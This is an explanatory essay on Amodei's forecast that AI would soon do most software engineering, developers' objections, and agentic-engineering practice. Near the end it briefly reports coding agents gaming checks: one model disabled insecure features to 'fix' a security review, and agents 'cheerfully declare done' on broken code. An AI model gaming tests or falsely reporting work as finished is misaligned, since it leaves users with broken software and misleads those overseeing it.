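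A job title is a poor measure of what happens to a job, because a company could rename all its software engineers "builders" without dismissing anyone, or dismiss half of them without changing the title. The words "start to" weaken the forecast further, since a few companies changing their titles would satisfy it. *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’* (Munis, 2026) reported Cherny's words accurately, but its full headline said that software engineers "could go extinct this year". Cherny later repeated the prediction to Platformer, but was more optimistic about jobs.

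He compared the change to the arrival of the printing press. Before printing, he said, few people could read and write, and scribes did it for everyone else. As literacy spread, scribes spent less time copying books and more on work they found interesting, such as bookbinding and illustration. His evidence was an interview with one contented scribe, from a historical document he did not name, which doesn't show how many other scribes found such work.

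The comparison also has an important flaw, because people learned to read and write for themselves after printing was invented. Cherny said that engineers using Claude Code still needed to understand the principles underneath, but that "in a year or two, it's not going to matter". On that view, most people would never learn to code. They would each have something like a cheap scribe, and would have to trust what it wrote. In February, Cherny no longer edited code by hand, but he still checked it, and said that people could not be "totally hands-off", especially with software that many people use. He most enjoyed working out what to build and talking to users. Kumar would probably have called this problem finding, and Amodei left it out when he listed an engineer's end-to-end tasks for Patel.

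On 8 January, before Davos, Sridhar Vembu, co-founder of the Indian business software company Zoho, wrote on X that one of his experienced engineers had built a security tool in his spare time over the past month. Vembu was "blown away by the depth and breadth" of it. Storyboard18 linked the post to his changing view of how productive developers could be with AI. On 6 February, he advised people who write code for a living to "start considering alternative livelihoods", and added "I include myself in this". Startup Pedia (2026) reproduced the post, which did not mention Amodei. Vembu gave two examples in it: someone with no coding experience had used AI to build an app for the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture, and Anthropic had used Claude to build a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run.

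Vembu answered Amodei directly in a separate post, which India Today's *Anthropic CEO claims software engineering will be obsolete in 12 months* (2026) reported on 7 February. Replying to a video clip, he wrote that people had "better pay attention to him because he has the best coding tool". The clip may not have contained the six-to-twelve-month forecast. India Today also quoted the Moore's Law line, which probably comes from the Wall Street Journal interview, so Vembu may have been answering that instead.

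Zoho could save money if AI made programming cheaper, but its customers might then build their own software instead of buying Zoho's. Vembu thought the wider outcome would depend on who owned the technology. Business Today's *‘I include myself’* (2026) reported that he hoped AI would let technology fade into the background and leave people more time for family, nature and faith. He feared that its owners would instead use it to concentrate power and collect rent from everyone else.

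Raghu Kishore Vempati, an engineering director at the consulting company Capgemini, called Vembu's advice premature the same day. Capgemini sells engineers' time, so he too had a professional interest in their future. He said that the ability to "compile C code" was no reason to look for another livelihood and dismissed what Claude had done as "statistical reconstruction". But Claude had written a compiler, which is much harder than using one. Vempati argued more convincingly that engineers are paid to "manage complexity, enforce security, and architect systems that survive reality". Writing a compiler is weak evidence that Claude can do most of that work, because C has a written standard and engineers can compare a new compiler's results with those of existing ones, while few companies can describe what they want from their software so precisely.

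## What developers objected

Like Vempati, many developers answered that engineers do much more than write code. They also objected that Anthropic's engineers are not typical, that the company profits when people believe the forecast, and that it was still hiring engineers. Some of these objections are stronger against the headlines than against what Amodei said.

Many of the comments come from Slashdot and Hacker News, two websites where people discuss technology news, mostly under pseudonyms. Neither these comments nor the social media posts that journalists quoted are a representative sample of the profession. Some commenters were responding to a stronger claim than Amodei's, because Slashdot's *AI Luminaries Clash At Davos Over How Close Human-Level Intelligence Really Is* opened with Kahn's version of the forecast, which left out Amodei's hedges.

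### Coding and the rest of the job

Ivan Turkovic, who has built and run software for more than twenty years, distinguished coding from engineering in an essay on 22 February. He accepted that AI coding tools had crossed "a genuine threshold", since prototypes that once took days now took hours and teams could write tests they had always put off. But he thought Amodei's example of engineers editing code written by a model showed only that AI can turn a solution into a working program once someone has decided on it, which he wrote "was never the hard part" of the job.

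In his experience, expensive failures come most often from people making decisions without understanding the business, the system or its security, not from bad code. The table applies his list of the remaining work to the bank that wants to let its customers freeze a lost card. The last column compares the list with the tasks Amodei mentioned to Patel in February.

| Remaining work | A question for the bank | Did Amodei mention it? |
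|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Should a freeze stop payments already under way? | No |
| Architecture | Which of the bank's systems should record the freeze? | In part, as design documents |
| Security | How does the bank know that the customer is the one lifting the freeze? | No |
| Scalability | What happens if a million customers freeze their cards on the same day? | In part, as testing and setting up computer clusters |
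| Maintenance | Will a new team understand in two years why it works this way? | In part, as memos |

The tasks Amodei named were examples, so he may have meant to include others. At Davos he had also said "end to end", which would ordinarily cover every row. Turkovic quoted "most, maybe all" but not "end to end". He accused Amodei of confusing engineering with writing code, but Amodei did not confuse them in the forecast.

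Turkovic is right about the evidence, though. Amodei used an example about coding to support a forecast about engineering, so he needed a reason to expect progress in one to carry over to the other. He gave Patel one in February. He was very confident about tasks with verifiable results, including end-to-end coding. He had a little more doubt about tasks such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, but he said models were already generalizing from verifiable tasks to others. Patel objected that a model that had mastered only verifiable tasks might still be unable to automate software engineering. Amodei replied that the long memos Patel gave as an example were not part of an engineer's job, and that models were "already almost there".

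Much of what Turkovic lists is more like writing a novel than writing code, because no test can show, for example, that the bank has chosen the right policy on pending payments. The forecast therefore depends on how well skills carry over from coding to work that can't be tested, and Amodei gave Patel no measurement of that.

Turkovic went further and wrote that AI tools "cannot" make such decisions, because the necessary context is inside the organisation. This is too strong, since organisations write much of their context down, and Patel pointed out that an AI can read all of a company's files and Slack messages in minutes. Context that nobody has written down is a harder problem. *The future of software engineering* (2026), the findings of a retreat held by the software consultancy Thoughtworks in February, gives examples from people who repair failing systems. A senior engineer may remember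 that a certain error code is a symptom of a deeper fault, or that when a particular service is overloaded, the database connections are the first thing to check. Participants suggested turning years of reports on past failures into a record that agents could search. Some organisations were already using AI to draft such reports, but people still had to add the nuance.

Other developers argued that faster coding would not deliver software much sooner. "Writing code was never the bottleneck", Rachel Laycock of Thoughtworks said in an interview that her colleague Martin Fowler quoted in *Fragments* (2026). She argued that if a company tests and releases software badly, AI only helps it pile up problems faster. At the retreat, one participant described teams that cleared their backlog in days with AI tools and then had to wait for other teams, architecture reviews and management decisions. Under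 Amdahl's law, the time spent on these other steps limits how much faster coding can speed up the whole process. These delays are a good reason to expect modest gains in practice, but they are weak evidence about what a model can do, because waiting for approval isn't a task that the model has failed to learn.

Users reported very different experiences of coding itself in the Slashdot thread *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*. The thread was about a podcast in which Amodei said that people and AI together currently write software better than either does alone. One user wrote that most of the job was working out what to build, and that coding was simple afterwards. Another had moved whole programs from the language Python to Go in an evening. A third had tried to move programs from R, a language for statistics, to Python, and got about four times as much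 code as the job needed. That user's customers supplied no specification beyond the old program. The user who had moved programs to Go blamed poor documentation in R programs. If that explanation is right, the disagreement supports Turkovic, because the model did well where somebody had already explained what the code was for.

The last comment in the thread was about responsibility. The user wrote that civil and aerospace engineers approve designs and answer for them if a bridge falls or a plane crashes, but nobody can punish Claude or, in practice, sue it. The user took Anthropic's unwillingness to accept full legal liability as a sign that the company privately doubts its models. That inference is weak, because software companies routinely limit their liability for code written by people, too. The point about responsibility is stronger, but one engineer might sign for the work of dozens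 of agents. The need for accountability would therefore keep some engineers employed, but it is unclear how many.

### Anthropic's engineers and a bank's

Turkovic also doubted that Anthropic's experience would carry over to other employers. Its engineers have some of the best models, build the tools themselves and work in a company organised around those tools. He contrasted them with an engineer at a financial institution who has to change a poorly documented, fifteen-year-old codebase while following complex regulations. He added that even Anthropic's engineers still do engineering, because they decide on the architecture, specify what the code should do and catch mistakes that look right at first.

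Research from Adam Tornhill's company, which Fowler summarised, gives this objection some support. The researchers had six language models refactor 5,000 real programs, reorganising the code without changing what it does. The risk of introducing a defect was 30% higher in less healthy code. If a model broke 10 of every 100 healthy programs, it would break 13 of every 100 unhealthy ones. That is a moderate difference, but much old business software is far worse than the unhealthy programs in the study, and Fowler expected the error rate to rise more steeply there.

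Large employers also adopt AI more slowly out of caution. At the Thoughtworks retreat, an employee of one large enterprise said the company deliberately stayed about three months behind the newest AI technology to manage the risks. Amodei told Patel about similar friction. At some companies, agents might not be able to work freely until somebody rewrites an old program that checks software before release. He said the model can rewrite the program, but a person still has to tell it to.

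The best reply to Turkovic is that people outside AI companies were working in much the same way. Simon Willison, an independent developer, said in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast* that he had not typed probably 95% of the code he produced, though he writes constantly about AI tools and so is hardly typical. In Anthropic's *Q&A* with Spotify, chief architect Niklas Gustavsson discussed using agents on 20 million lines of code. That codebase is closer to the one Turkovic had in mind than a start-up's would be, but Anthropic published the interview to promote its product, and Spotify doesn't face a bank's regulations.

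Old code also proved less of a barrier than Turkovic suggested. Thoughtworks' *The Future of Software Engineering* (2026) reports on a second retreat, held in Switzerland in late June, where participants described using AI to modernise mainframe systems. One team had built a compiler for COBOL, a language from 1959 that many banks still use, in three days for about $5,000 in AI usage fees. Another had worked out an undocumented, encrypted file format from the 1990s by having a model look for patterns in the bytes.

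Participants recorded how the old system behaved and turned the record into tests, analysed the program mathematically, and then ran the new version on real data. They kept known bugs unless the client agreed to fix them, because other systems might depend on those bugs. In a migration, engineers can compare the new version's behaviour with the old one's. They have no such reference when the bank wants a feature it has never had, so success at migration does not fully answer Turkovic's objection.

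### A company that sells coding agents

One highly rated comment in the Slashdot thread on the centaur phase was titled "Man selling software overstates its capabilities." In the thread about Davos, another user argued that Amodei and Hassabis disagreed because of how their companies make money. Google earns its money from advertising and can be realistic about AI, the user wrote, while Anthropic and OpenAI only do AI and would lose their investors if they sounded doubtful. This difference between the businesses would explain the disagreement without showing which man is right. It would do so even if neither were lying, because people who believe in short timelines are more likely to found or join AI companies.

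Defenders of Amodei pointed to his conduct, with one Slashdot user writing that he kept advertising out of Claude and refused military uses he considered unethical. That may be a reason to think he is sincere, but he could still be wrong about the date. Vembu gave a better reply, that people should pay attention to Amodei because he has the best coding tool. Someone who sees new models early has information that critics lack, though having that tool also gives Amodei a commercial interest.

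A LessWrong post, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, offers a cleverer defence. If everyone else expects a change in five years and you expect it in three to six months, you could predict two years and still look very perceptive if it came early. A prediction of a few months sounds incredible and may soon prove wrong, so the post argues that only someone committed to honesty would publish it. The argument covers Amodei's reputation as a forecaster but leaves out his customers and investors, who may spend money now because of a short date and may not ask for it back if he is wrong. His record would be better evidence, but people dispute that too. The same post treats his 2025 forecast about AI-written code as confirmed, while Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* judged that it had not come true on time.

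Exaggeration mattered to developers because their managers might act on it. One Slashdot user had seen an email telling a software sales team that it could use Google's Gemini to build any product a customer asked for, without coding skills. The user pointed out that if this worked, the customer could build the product too and would have no reason to buy it. Participants at the June retreat complained that boards and chief executives judged AI by vendors' demonstrations and by how well it wrote reports. One participant estimated that the realistic near-term gain across the whole development process was two to three times, not ten. Even a correct forecast of models' future abilities could lead companies to cut staff too early.

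### Why Anthropic was still hiring

In the Slashdot thread on the centaur phase, one user asked whether Anthropic had replaced its own engineers, since it "should know best how to do it". Another answered, "Because time proceeds at a finite pace." The reply is fair, because the forecast window had not yet opened in February 2026 and Anthropic could still need engineers without contradicting the forecast.

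The Hacker News user kylem866 objected in late February by comparing Anthropic's monthly job openings for software engineers with its executives' statements about AI replacing engineers. Openings had risen by 170% since January 2025, and the rise was accelerating. By May the company had 429 open engineering roles, according to an India Today article that JL (2026) reposted with a comment in *Anthropic Says Software Engineers Will Be Obsolete*.

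A 170% rise means 2.7 times as many openings. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold in 2025, so openings grew much more slowly than the business. This could be because Anthropic gets more work out of each engineer, but software companies can often sell more without hiring in proportion, so AI may not be the reason.

Job advertisements are also a poor measure of hiring. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, warned that one advertisement may lead to one hire, ten or none. In the data they collected in early March, 31% of Anthropic's openings were in sales and related work, up from 17% a year earlier. Jobs helping customers to adopt AI had grown from 5% to 11% of all openings. Some of these jobs have "engineer" in the title, so a count of engineering jobs depends partly on whether it includes them.

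Boris Cherny gave Anthropic's answer, which Willison (2026) published on his blog on 14 February. Cherny said that "someone has to prompt the Claudes, talk to customers, coordinate with other teams" and decide what to build next. He added that "great engineers are more important than ever", which offers little comfort to engineers who are merely good. His answer explains the hiring, but he also concedes part of Turkovic's argument, because deciding what to build is close to the first item on Turkovic's list, understanding what a system needs to do. Five days later Cherny predicted that the job title would start to disappear by the end of the year.

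JL suggested that companies might need more engineers for now to hasten the end of the profession. That fits Amodei's account of AI speeding up the development of better AI. A company racing to build the next model will pay for anyone who saves it a few weeks, even if it expects to need fewer people later. But a company that expected not to need engineers by January 2027 would have little reason to recruit hundreds of them in the spring of 2026. The hiring is therefore decent evidence against the forecast if it was about employment, but very weak evidence against it if it was about what AI would be able to do.

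### Amodei's clarification to Patel

Amodei answered several of these objections in his February interview, although he was responding to Patel, not to Turkovic or the forums. Patel had asked what "almost there" meant, since compilers already write all the instructions a computer runs and nobody says they have replaced engineers. Amodei agreed that lines of code were a poor measure. The table gives his comments on each step from AI-written code to lower demand for engineers.

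| Step | What Amodei said about it |
|---|---|
| Models write 90% of the code | A "very weak criterion", which Anthropic and many of its customers had already met |
| Models write all of the code | "A big difference in productivity" compared with 90% |
| Models do 90% of engineers' end-to-end tasks | These include compiling, setting up environments, testing features and writing memos |
| Models do all of today's engineering tasks | Engineers would not be "out of a job", because they could do "new higher-level things" |
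| Demand for engineers falls by 90% | "Which I think will happen", with no date |

The Davos forecast, which covered "most, maybe all" of the work, matches the third and fourth steps. Critics who pointed to Anthropic's job openings were arguing about the fifth. Amodei was also not backing away from an earlier prediction of mass layoffs. Chiang's notes on his Wall Street Journal interview show that he had already said at Davos that engineers still had work to do.

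However, the word "today's" makes the forecast easier to meet. Suppose that by January 2027 agents can do everything the bank's engineers did in January 2026, and the engineers now direct and check the agents. Amodei's fourth step would have come true even though the bank still employed the same people. Turkovic, who expected the role to change rather than disappear, could also say he had been right.

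Amodei and participants at the June retreat disagreed about how long the new work would last. Amodei compared it to chess, where 15 to 20 years ago a person checking a computer's moves could beat a computer playing alone. Computers have since overtaken such pairs, and he thought the equivalent phase in software might be "very brief". The retreat participants used the same example to argue the opposite, saying that a person working with a chess program was arguably still the best player. Chess is a poor guide either way, because its rules fix the goal of every game, while deciding on the goal is part of an engineer's job.

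Patel also asked where all the new software was. People reported starting many projects with Claude Code, but he could not see a "renaissance of software" in the outside world. Amodei accepted this as a reason why change would not be instant, but still expected it to be very fast. Neither gave a count of new software.

### Juniors and mid-level engineers at the Thoughtworks retreat

At Davos, Amodei had said he could foresee Anthropic needing fewer junior staff and, later, fewer intermediate staff. The Thoughtworks retreat reached nearly the opposite conclusion, though not in response to him. According to Thoughtworks' *The future of software development retreat*, Fowler and the company hosted it in Deer Valley, Utah, on 1–3 February. Annie Vella's *Finding Comfort in the Uncertainty* (2026) puts attendance at about 40 invited practitioners, researchers and technical leaders. They met under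 the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not name the speaker.

On 14 February Willison posted a passage from the findings that describes junior developers as "more profitable than they have ever been", because AI tools shorten the early period in which a new recruit takes up more of a team's time than they save. Juniors also have no old habits to unlearn. The findings describe them as a "call option on future productivity", meaning that an employer pays a modest salary now for the chance of a much more valuable engineer later. The greater worry was about mid-level engineers who joined during the industry's decade-long hiring boom and may never have learned the fundamentals. They make up most of the profession and are hard to retrain, and no organisation had worked out how to do it.

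The case for juniors is weaker than the confident wording suggests. The findings include no figures on what juniors cost or earn for their employers. They do include an unnamed research firm's data, covering 500 companies, which showed that staff engineers, a senior technical grade, used AI less often than juniors but saved more time per week when they did use it. Juniors may well pick up the tools faster, but an employer that cares about the time saved would have a reason to prefer experienced people.

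Participants were also judging their own prospects. In an earlier instalment of *Fragments*, Fowler wrote that the group saw a bright future for senior developers in architectural work, "as befits a gathering of many senior developers". As far as the published findings show, no comparable group of mid-level engineers was there to disagree.

By the second retreat, in June, the optimism about juniors had faded. Senior people in at least six sessions feared that juniors would never learn good judgement if agents took over the difficult code and production failures they used to learn it from. Some teams were already trying remedies, such as having a senior engineer lead the design discussion while juniors prompt the agents. Participants still thought that the middle of the profession was under the most strain, especially people with seven to ten years' experience. They now worried that models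 often surpassed these engineers at skills they had spent years mastering, whereas in February the concern had been that they had learned too little. The difference matters to employers because training in fundamentals helps only if the engineers have learned too little.

### Developers who agreed or welcomed the change

Not every developer was defensive. Turkovic welcomed the automation of routine coding, which he thought drained many experienced engineers, and hoped it would leave more time for architecture, security and product decisions. But he expected trouble for engineers whose main value was writing code quickly and correctly. Grady Booch, a well-known software designer who dismisses claims about AGI, wrote that Claude's abilities had left him "gobsmacked", according to an article that Fowler quoted. Booch sees AI as another in a long line of tools that let programmers work at a higher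 level, and he advised worried developers to "be calm".

One Slashdot user had spent most of a career reviewing other people's code for slow performance and timing-dependent errors. They found the best models' code as good as any they had reviewed, and often better, but said that you "still need to know what you're doing" to instruct the model. Another user accepted the bleakest version of the forecast, writing that the internet had destroyed other people's industries while programmers prospered, and that the same thing was about to happen to programmers.

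In kylem866's thread, ryanmcl described using AI to build and release an app with payments and voice cloning, eight months after starting to code with no experience. ryanmcl still made the architectural decisions and debugged failures at two in the morning. Such newcomers, ryanmcl thought, would create more work for senior engineers because they would need guidance. That is possible, but only if the newcomers can pay for the help and don't ask Claude instead.

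## How "agentic engineering" was named and how it works

The app that ryanmcl built with AI falls between two ways of working that developers were trying to tell apart in early 2026. In vibe coding, a person asks an AI for code and accepts the result without reading it closely. In agentic engineering, professionals direct coding agents and are responsible for the quality of what the agents produce. Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and later led AI development at Tesla, coined "vibe coding" and popularized "agentic engineering".

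### Karpathy's two posts

Karpathy introduced vibe coding in a post on X in February 2025. He described accepting every change the AI proposed without reading it, then pasting any error messages back in without comment. If that didn't fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. He thought this was "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

By late March 2025, Willison was complaining that people had started using "vibe coding" for any code an AI had written. He argued that code a developer has reviewed, tested and understood isn't vibe coding, even if the AI wrote every line. Developers who worked this way had no agreed name for the practice.

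Karpathy suggested the name "agentic engineering" in a post on 4 February 2026, the first anniversary of "vibe coding". gu-log's *Vibe Coding Turns One* (2026) reproduces the post in full. He wrote that a year earlier, the models were so limited that people mostly used vibe coding for fun projects and demos, and "it almost worked". Now programming with AI agents was "increasingly becoming a default workflow for professionals", though they supervised and checked the work more closely than vibe coders did. The goal was to get the benefit of agents without losing quality. Many people had tried to find a better name for this, he said, and "agentic engineering" was his "current favorite".

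He chose "agentic" because "you are not writing the code directly 99% of the time" but directing and overseeing agents that do. He chose "engineering" because the work takes expertise that people can learn and improve. He expected both the models and the agents built on them to keep improving in 2026, and was excited about "the product of the two".

Karpathy's 99% was not a measurement, and he cited no data on how many professionals worked this way. Nine days earlier, in *LLM Coding Notes*, Karpathy (2026) had put his own split at 80% agents and 20% edits and touch-ups, compared with about 80% manual coding and 20% agents in November 2025. As with Amodei's figures for AI-written code, even an accurate 99% would not mean agents did 99% of the job.

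Karpathy's opinion of the tools had changed quickly. In October 2025, he told Patel that AI agents could not yet do an employee's work because "they just don't work". He thought coding agents were good at routine code, but he had found them unhelpful on nanochat, his small, unusual program for building a ChatGPT-style model. Willison recorded him writing on 26 February 2026 that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". By that account, the tools had been good enough for only about two months when he called them an emerging default. That is very little time for a profession to change its habits, so his qualifier "increasingly becoming" is important.

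Karpathy was running Eureka Labs, an AI education company, when he wrote the post. He did not join Amodei's company, Anthropic, until May 2026.

### The date of the post and earlier uses of the term

Sources date Karpathy's anniversary post to 4, 5 or 8 February, but 4 February is correct. TeamDay's *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering* (2026) reproduces the post with that date, and Addy Osmani was already discussing Karpathy's suggestion in *Agentic Engineering* (2026), an essay dated the same day.

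Outlook Business' *Software Engineering Might be Obsolete Soon, 'Agentic Engineering' is the Future* (2026) dates Karpathy's post to 5 February. This may be a time-zone difference, since the magazine is Indian and late morning in California is already the next day in India. The third date appears in Pan's *Karpathy Says Vibe Coding Is Passe at Its One-Year Anniversary* (2026) and probably comes from Business Insider's *The guy who coined 'vibe-coding' says the next big thing* (2026), published on 8 February. Pan also credits Karpathy with saying that agents now complete more than 20 actions before they need human input, but the post does not contain this claim.

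In *What is agentic engineering?*, an explainer for IBM, Gutowska (2026) credited Karpathy with coining the term, but others used it before him. Peter Steinberger, a developer who had founded a PDF software company, published a reading list for "agentic engineers" in August 2025. He wrote in *Just Talk To It* that agentic engineering "now writes pretty much 100% of my code". Willison linked to that essay on 14 October 2025, almost four months before Karpathy's post. Karpathy had said he preferred the term but had not claimed to invent it.

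Steinberger used the term for a looser way of working than Osmani described. He ran between three and eight agents at once, most of them in the same folder, and had stopped writing detailed specifications first, as Willison noted. Stellar Moments' *Peter Steinberger* (2026), which summarizes a January podcast interview, is subtitled "I Ship Code I Don't Read". Steinberger relied on automated checks he had built around his agents, so his code was tested even though, as in vibe coding, nobody reviewed it. People who call themselves agentic engineers may therefore disagree about whether anyone has to read the code.

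### Osmani's method, applied to a login limit

Osmani works on AI at Google Cloud, and Google sells its own coding agents. He had also just written a book about programming with AI. In his essay he compared an agent to a "fast but unreliable junior developer who needs constant oversight" and explained how to supervise an agent. Suppose the bank from the earlier examples uses his method to add a limit on failed logins, so that nobody can break into an account by guessing thousands of passwords.

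The work begins with a written specification. Osmani wanted this done before anyone prompted an agent, because he thought projects go wrong when vibe coders skip it. The bank's engineer writes that after five wrong passwords within 15 minutes, the system must refuse further attempts on that account for 15 minutes, even with the correct password. A successful login resets the count. The engineer decides what the specification says, but an agent can help draft it, perhaps by asking what a blocked customer should see.

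She then divides the work into tasks small enough to check: storing failed attempts, enforcing the limit, and writing the message for blocked customers. She also decides to keep the count in the bank's main database, because the login page runs on several servers and a count kept on one server would miss attempts that reached the others.

For the second task, she gives an agent the specification, points it to the login code and tells it to leave the password reset page alone. The agent reads the code, edits three files and runs the bank's existing tests. It fixes a test it broke, then returns a pull request with the new code, four new tests and a short summary.

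Osmani's rule is to review the agent's code as strictly as a colleague's pull request and to reject any part you can't explain. The engineer finds that the agent has built a general system for limiting every kind of request, with settings that nobody asked for. When she objects, the agent cuts the code from 400 lines to 60. She also has it delete an old function it left behind that the program no longer uses.

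Osmani called testing the biggest difference between agentic engineering and vibe coding. With good tests, an agent can keep correcting its work until every test passes. Without them, he warned, it will "cheerfully declare 'done' on broken code". The table lists the agent's four tests and one that neither the agent nor the engineer thought of.

| Test | Correct result | Agent's first version |
|---|---|---|
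| The right password at the first attempt | Login succeeds | Passes |
| Five wrong passwords, then the right one | Login refused | Passes |
| Four wrong passwords, the right one, four more wrong ones, then the right one | Both correct logins succeed | Passes |
| Five wrong passwords, a 16-minute wait, then the right one | Login succeeds | Passes |
| Five wrong passwords, each with different capital letters in the email address, then the right one | Login refused | Missing; it would fail |

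The agent's code counts failed logins by the email address exactly as the customer types it, but the rest of the login system ignores capitalization. Ana@example.com and ana@example.com therefore open the same account but have separate counts. Each of the address's 13 letters can be uppercase or lowercase, which gives 2^13, or 8,192, spellings. At five guesses per spelling, an attacker gets 40,960 guesses every 15 minutes instead of five.

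Rerunning the four tests won't reveal this, because they all use a single spelling. Once someone adds the fifth test, the agent can quickly fix the code by counting failures against the account's permanent ID number. The engineer might also spot the problem in review, or ask a second agent to try to get round the limit. But she has to know enough to be suspicious, which is one reason Osmani thought the method benefits senior engineers most. He feared that juniors who relied on AI too early would learn to produce code they couldn't debug.

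According to Dubach in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy later described a similar, real error. He had used an agent to build MenuGen, an app that illustrates restaurant menus. The agent matched people's payment accounts to their Google accounts by email address instead of a permanent ID, so the match failed when someone used a different address for each account.

Under Osmani's method, the team still has to maintain the documentation, monitor the system and fix what breaks after the code goes live. Two weeks after the release, the bank notices that it is blocking customers who never mistyped a password, because someone is entering wrong passwords on purpose to lock them out. The code does what the specification requires and passes all five tests, so the mistake is in the specification. The team could slow down repeated guesses or block the attacker's connection instead of the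 account. An agent could suggest and build these fixes, but the bank has to choose between them and answer for the choice. Turkovic thought AI tools would leave this kind of work to people.

Osmani gave little evidence of how well all this works. He wrote that many experienced engineers were becoming two to five times as productive, sometimes more, without losing quality, but he cited no study and called for better ways to measure whether AI-assisted work produces reliable software. The case for thorough testing has more support. Coding agents at the company Reco rewrote JSONata, a tool for querying data, in another programming language in seven hours for $400, using the tests that came with the original. The team then ran the old and new versions side by side for a week to confirm they matched. At the online shopping company Shopify, chief executive Tobias Lütke had an agent try about 120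 ways to speed up a 20-year-old program, which became 53% faster on benchmarks. Willison (2026) thought that effort would have been impossible without the program's 974 tests. In both cases, as in the mainframe migrations discussed at the June retreat, people had already worked out the correct behaviour, so the bank should not expect the same speed on a new feature.

### What goes wrong

In his January notes, Karpathy wrote that agents' mistakes were no longer simple syntax errors but "subtle conceptual errors that a slightly sloppy, hasty junior dev might do". He said that agents most often made a wrong assumption and carried on without checking it, and that they rarely asked for clarification, pointed out inconsistencies or objected to a bad idea. The passage appears in a Hacker News discussion started by bigwheels (2026). Even atmoio, in *There is no skill in AI coding*, wrote that Karpathy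 had "put a name on patterns many observed".

Karpathy also complained that agents wrote too much code. They would write 1,000 lines, then cut them to 100 as soon as he asked whether there was a simpler way. They left behind code that the program no longer used, and sometimes changed or deleted comments and code unrelated to the task. He advised watching agents "like a hawk" on any code that matters, but found it very hard to imagine going back to coding by hand.

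These faults make each other worse. A wrong assumption is harder to find in 400 lines than in 60, and an agent that writes both the code and the tests can build that assumption into both, as it did at the bank. Osmani's method relies on review and testing to catch errors, so it is weakest when nobody checks the agent's tests against an independent idea of what the software should do.

Somebody turned Karpathy's complaints into a file of four standing instructions that developers can give their agents, such as not to assume and not to hide confusion. *Karpathy Skills* (2026), which promises "instant improvement", reports that the file had more than 40,000 stars, GitHub's version of likes, by April 2026. The stars show that many people recognised the problems, but they don't measure whether the instructions solve them. Karpathy had written that agents kept making these mistakes despite his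 "few simple attempts" to correct them in the same kind of file.

Agents can also handle tests poorly. *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project* (2026) describes agents that ran plenty of tests as they worked but never saved them unless told to. They often did not rerun those tests after finishing a change. If the bank's engineer ran the capital-letters test once without saving it, another agent could bring the error back six months later without anyone noticing.

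Stronger models still fail in this way. In October 2026, Willison quoted a team that had asked GPT-6 Astra to apply the fixes from a security review. The model "made the insecure things secure by turning them off", and every feature in the team's product stopped working. At the bank, an agent could pass every test that requires a refusal by refusing all logins. The first test in the table would catch this, though it looks too obvious to be worth writing.

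The method also fails because of how people use it. In the discussion of Karpathy's notes, the user Macha described colleagues who pasted a request into an agent and released the result once it passed the existing tests, without understanding it well. They had tested code more, and been better prepared to support it, when they wrote it themselves. According to Dubach, Karpathy also came to check less. He said in an interview with the investment firm Sequoia that the models released around December had needed so little correction that he trusted them more and more, "and then I was vibe coding".

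Mario Zechner, who created the coding agent Pi, thought the speed of agents was a danger. One person can add only a limited number of mistakes to a program in a day, but a group of agents can write 20,000 lines in a few hours, and small mistakes accumulate before anyone notices. Zechner advised developers to limit how much code their agents write each day to what they can review, and to write the most important parts of the design by hand. Someone who can review 500 lines an hour would need 40 hours for those 20,000 lines, so following this advice would remove much of the gain in speed. Willison agreed about the problem but was not convinced that writing by hand was the best answer.

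Lalit Maganti's experience supports Zechner's concern about design. Maganti had wanted to build a set of tools for the database language SQLite for eight years, and built it in three months with AI. The first version worked as a demonstration, but its design was so incoherent that Maganti threw it away and started again, making far more of the decisions personally. Because AI made changes easy, Maganti had been tempted to keep putting off important design choices. Maganti explained that code has a right answer, at least locally, because it runs and passes its tests, but "Design doesn't". This is only one project, but it fits Amodei's admission that he was less certain about tasks whose results are hard to verify.

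### Willison's working patterns

Willison began publishing a guide to these techniques in February 2026. In *What is agentic engineering?*, he defined the term as developing software "with the assistance of coding agents". This is broader than Karpathy's definition because it doesn't require people to stop writing code. Willison thought there was still "so much stuff" for people to do, starting with working out what code to write.

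Willison's guide, *Agentic Engineering Patterns*, gives three of its 16 chapters to testing. One recommends red/green test-driven development, an older technique in which a programmer writes the test before the code. The test should fail at first (red) and pass once the code works (green). A test that passes before the feature exists can't show that the feature works, so it's important to see it fail first. Willison used the technique to build a program that searches files for passwords and similar secrets. He wrote a careful description of what the program should do, then told Claude Code to build it test-first. He also advised starting each session by having the agent run the existing tests. gu-log explained that this teaches the agent how to run them and shows it roughly how big the project is.

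Willison doesn't think passing tests is enough. His rule is never to assume that an AI's code works until somebody or something has run it. At the bank, the agent could open the login page in a browser and type wrong passwords, as a customer might. This might reveal a blank error message, which none of the tests in the table would catch.

Other chapters cover the practical limits of agents. A model can usually work with at most about a million tokens (pieces of words) at one time, and Willison noted that results are often better below 200,000. To stay within these limits, an agent can give part of a large task to a subagent, which has its own memory. Willison also recommended keeping every change in Git, the standard system for recording versions of code, so that people can investigate and undo an agent's mistakes. Although models don't learn from past mistakes, a team can update the agents'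 instructions. After finding the capital-letters error, for example, the bank could tell its agents always to identify customers by account number.

Willison also told developers not to submit pull requests containing code they haven't reviewed themselves, since that leaves the review to a colleague. If the code is worse than before, he argued, the team should find out which part of its process is causing the problem, because "Shipping worse code with agents is a choice." That choice is easier for an independent developer than for an employee whose manager has already promised the feature to a customer.

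By September 2026, some of the heaviest users of agents were trying to reduce human review. Van Eyck (2026) wrote in *Agentic Engineering Weekly for September 18-27, 2026* that "nobody serious" still asked whether agents could write the code, and that the question had become who would verify it, how cheaply, and how people could supervise without taking part in every step. This approach is closer to Steinberger's than to Osmani's. Reducing review also matters for the Davos forecast, because a model can't do an engineer's work end to end while a person has to check every change.

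### How Outlook Business made one story out of three

Karpathy was marking an anniversary, and Osmani was responding to Karpathy's choice of name. Neither mentioned Amodei or Davos. Outlook Business made the connection by opening with the Davos forecast, without the words "I think, I don't know", and then writing that Karpathy "describes this more advanced shift in software development" as agentic engineering. A reader would naturally think Amodei and Karpathy were talking about the same thing.

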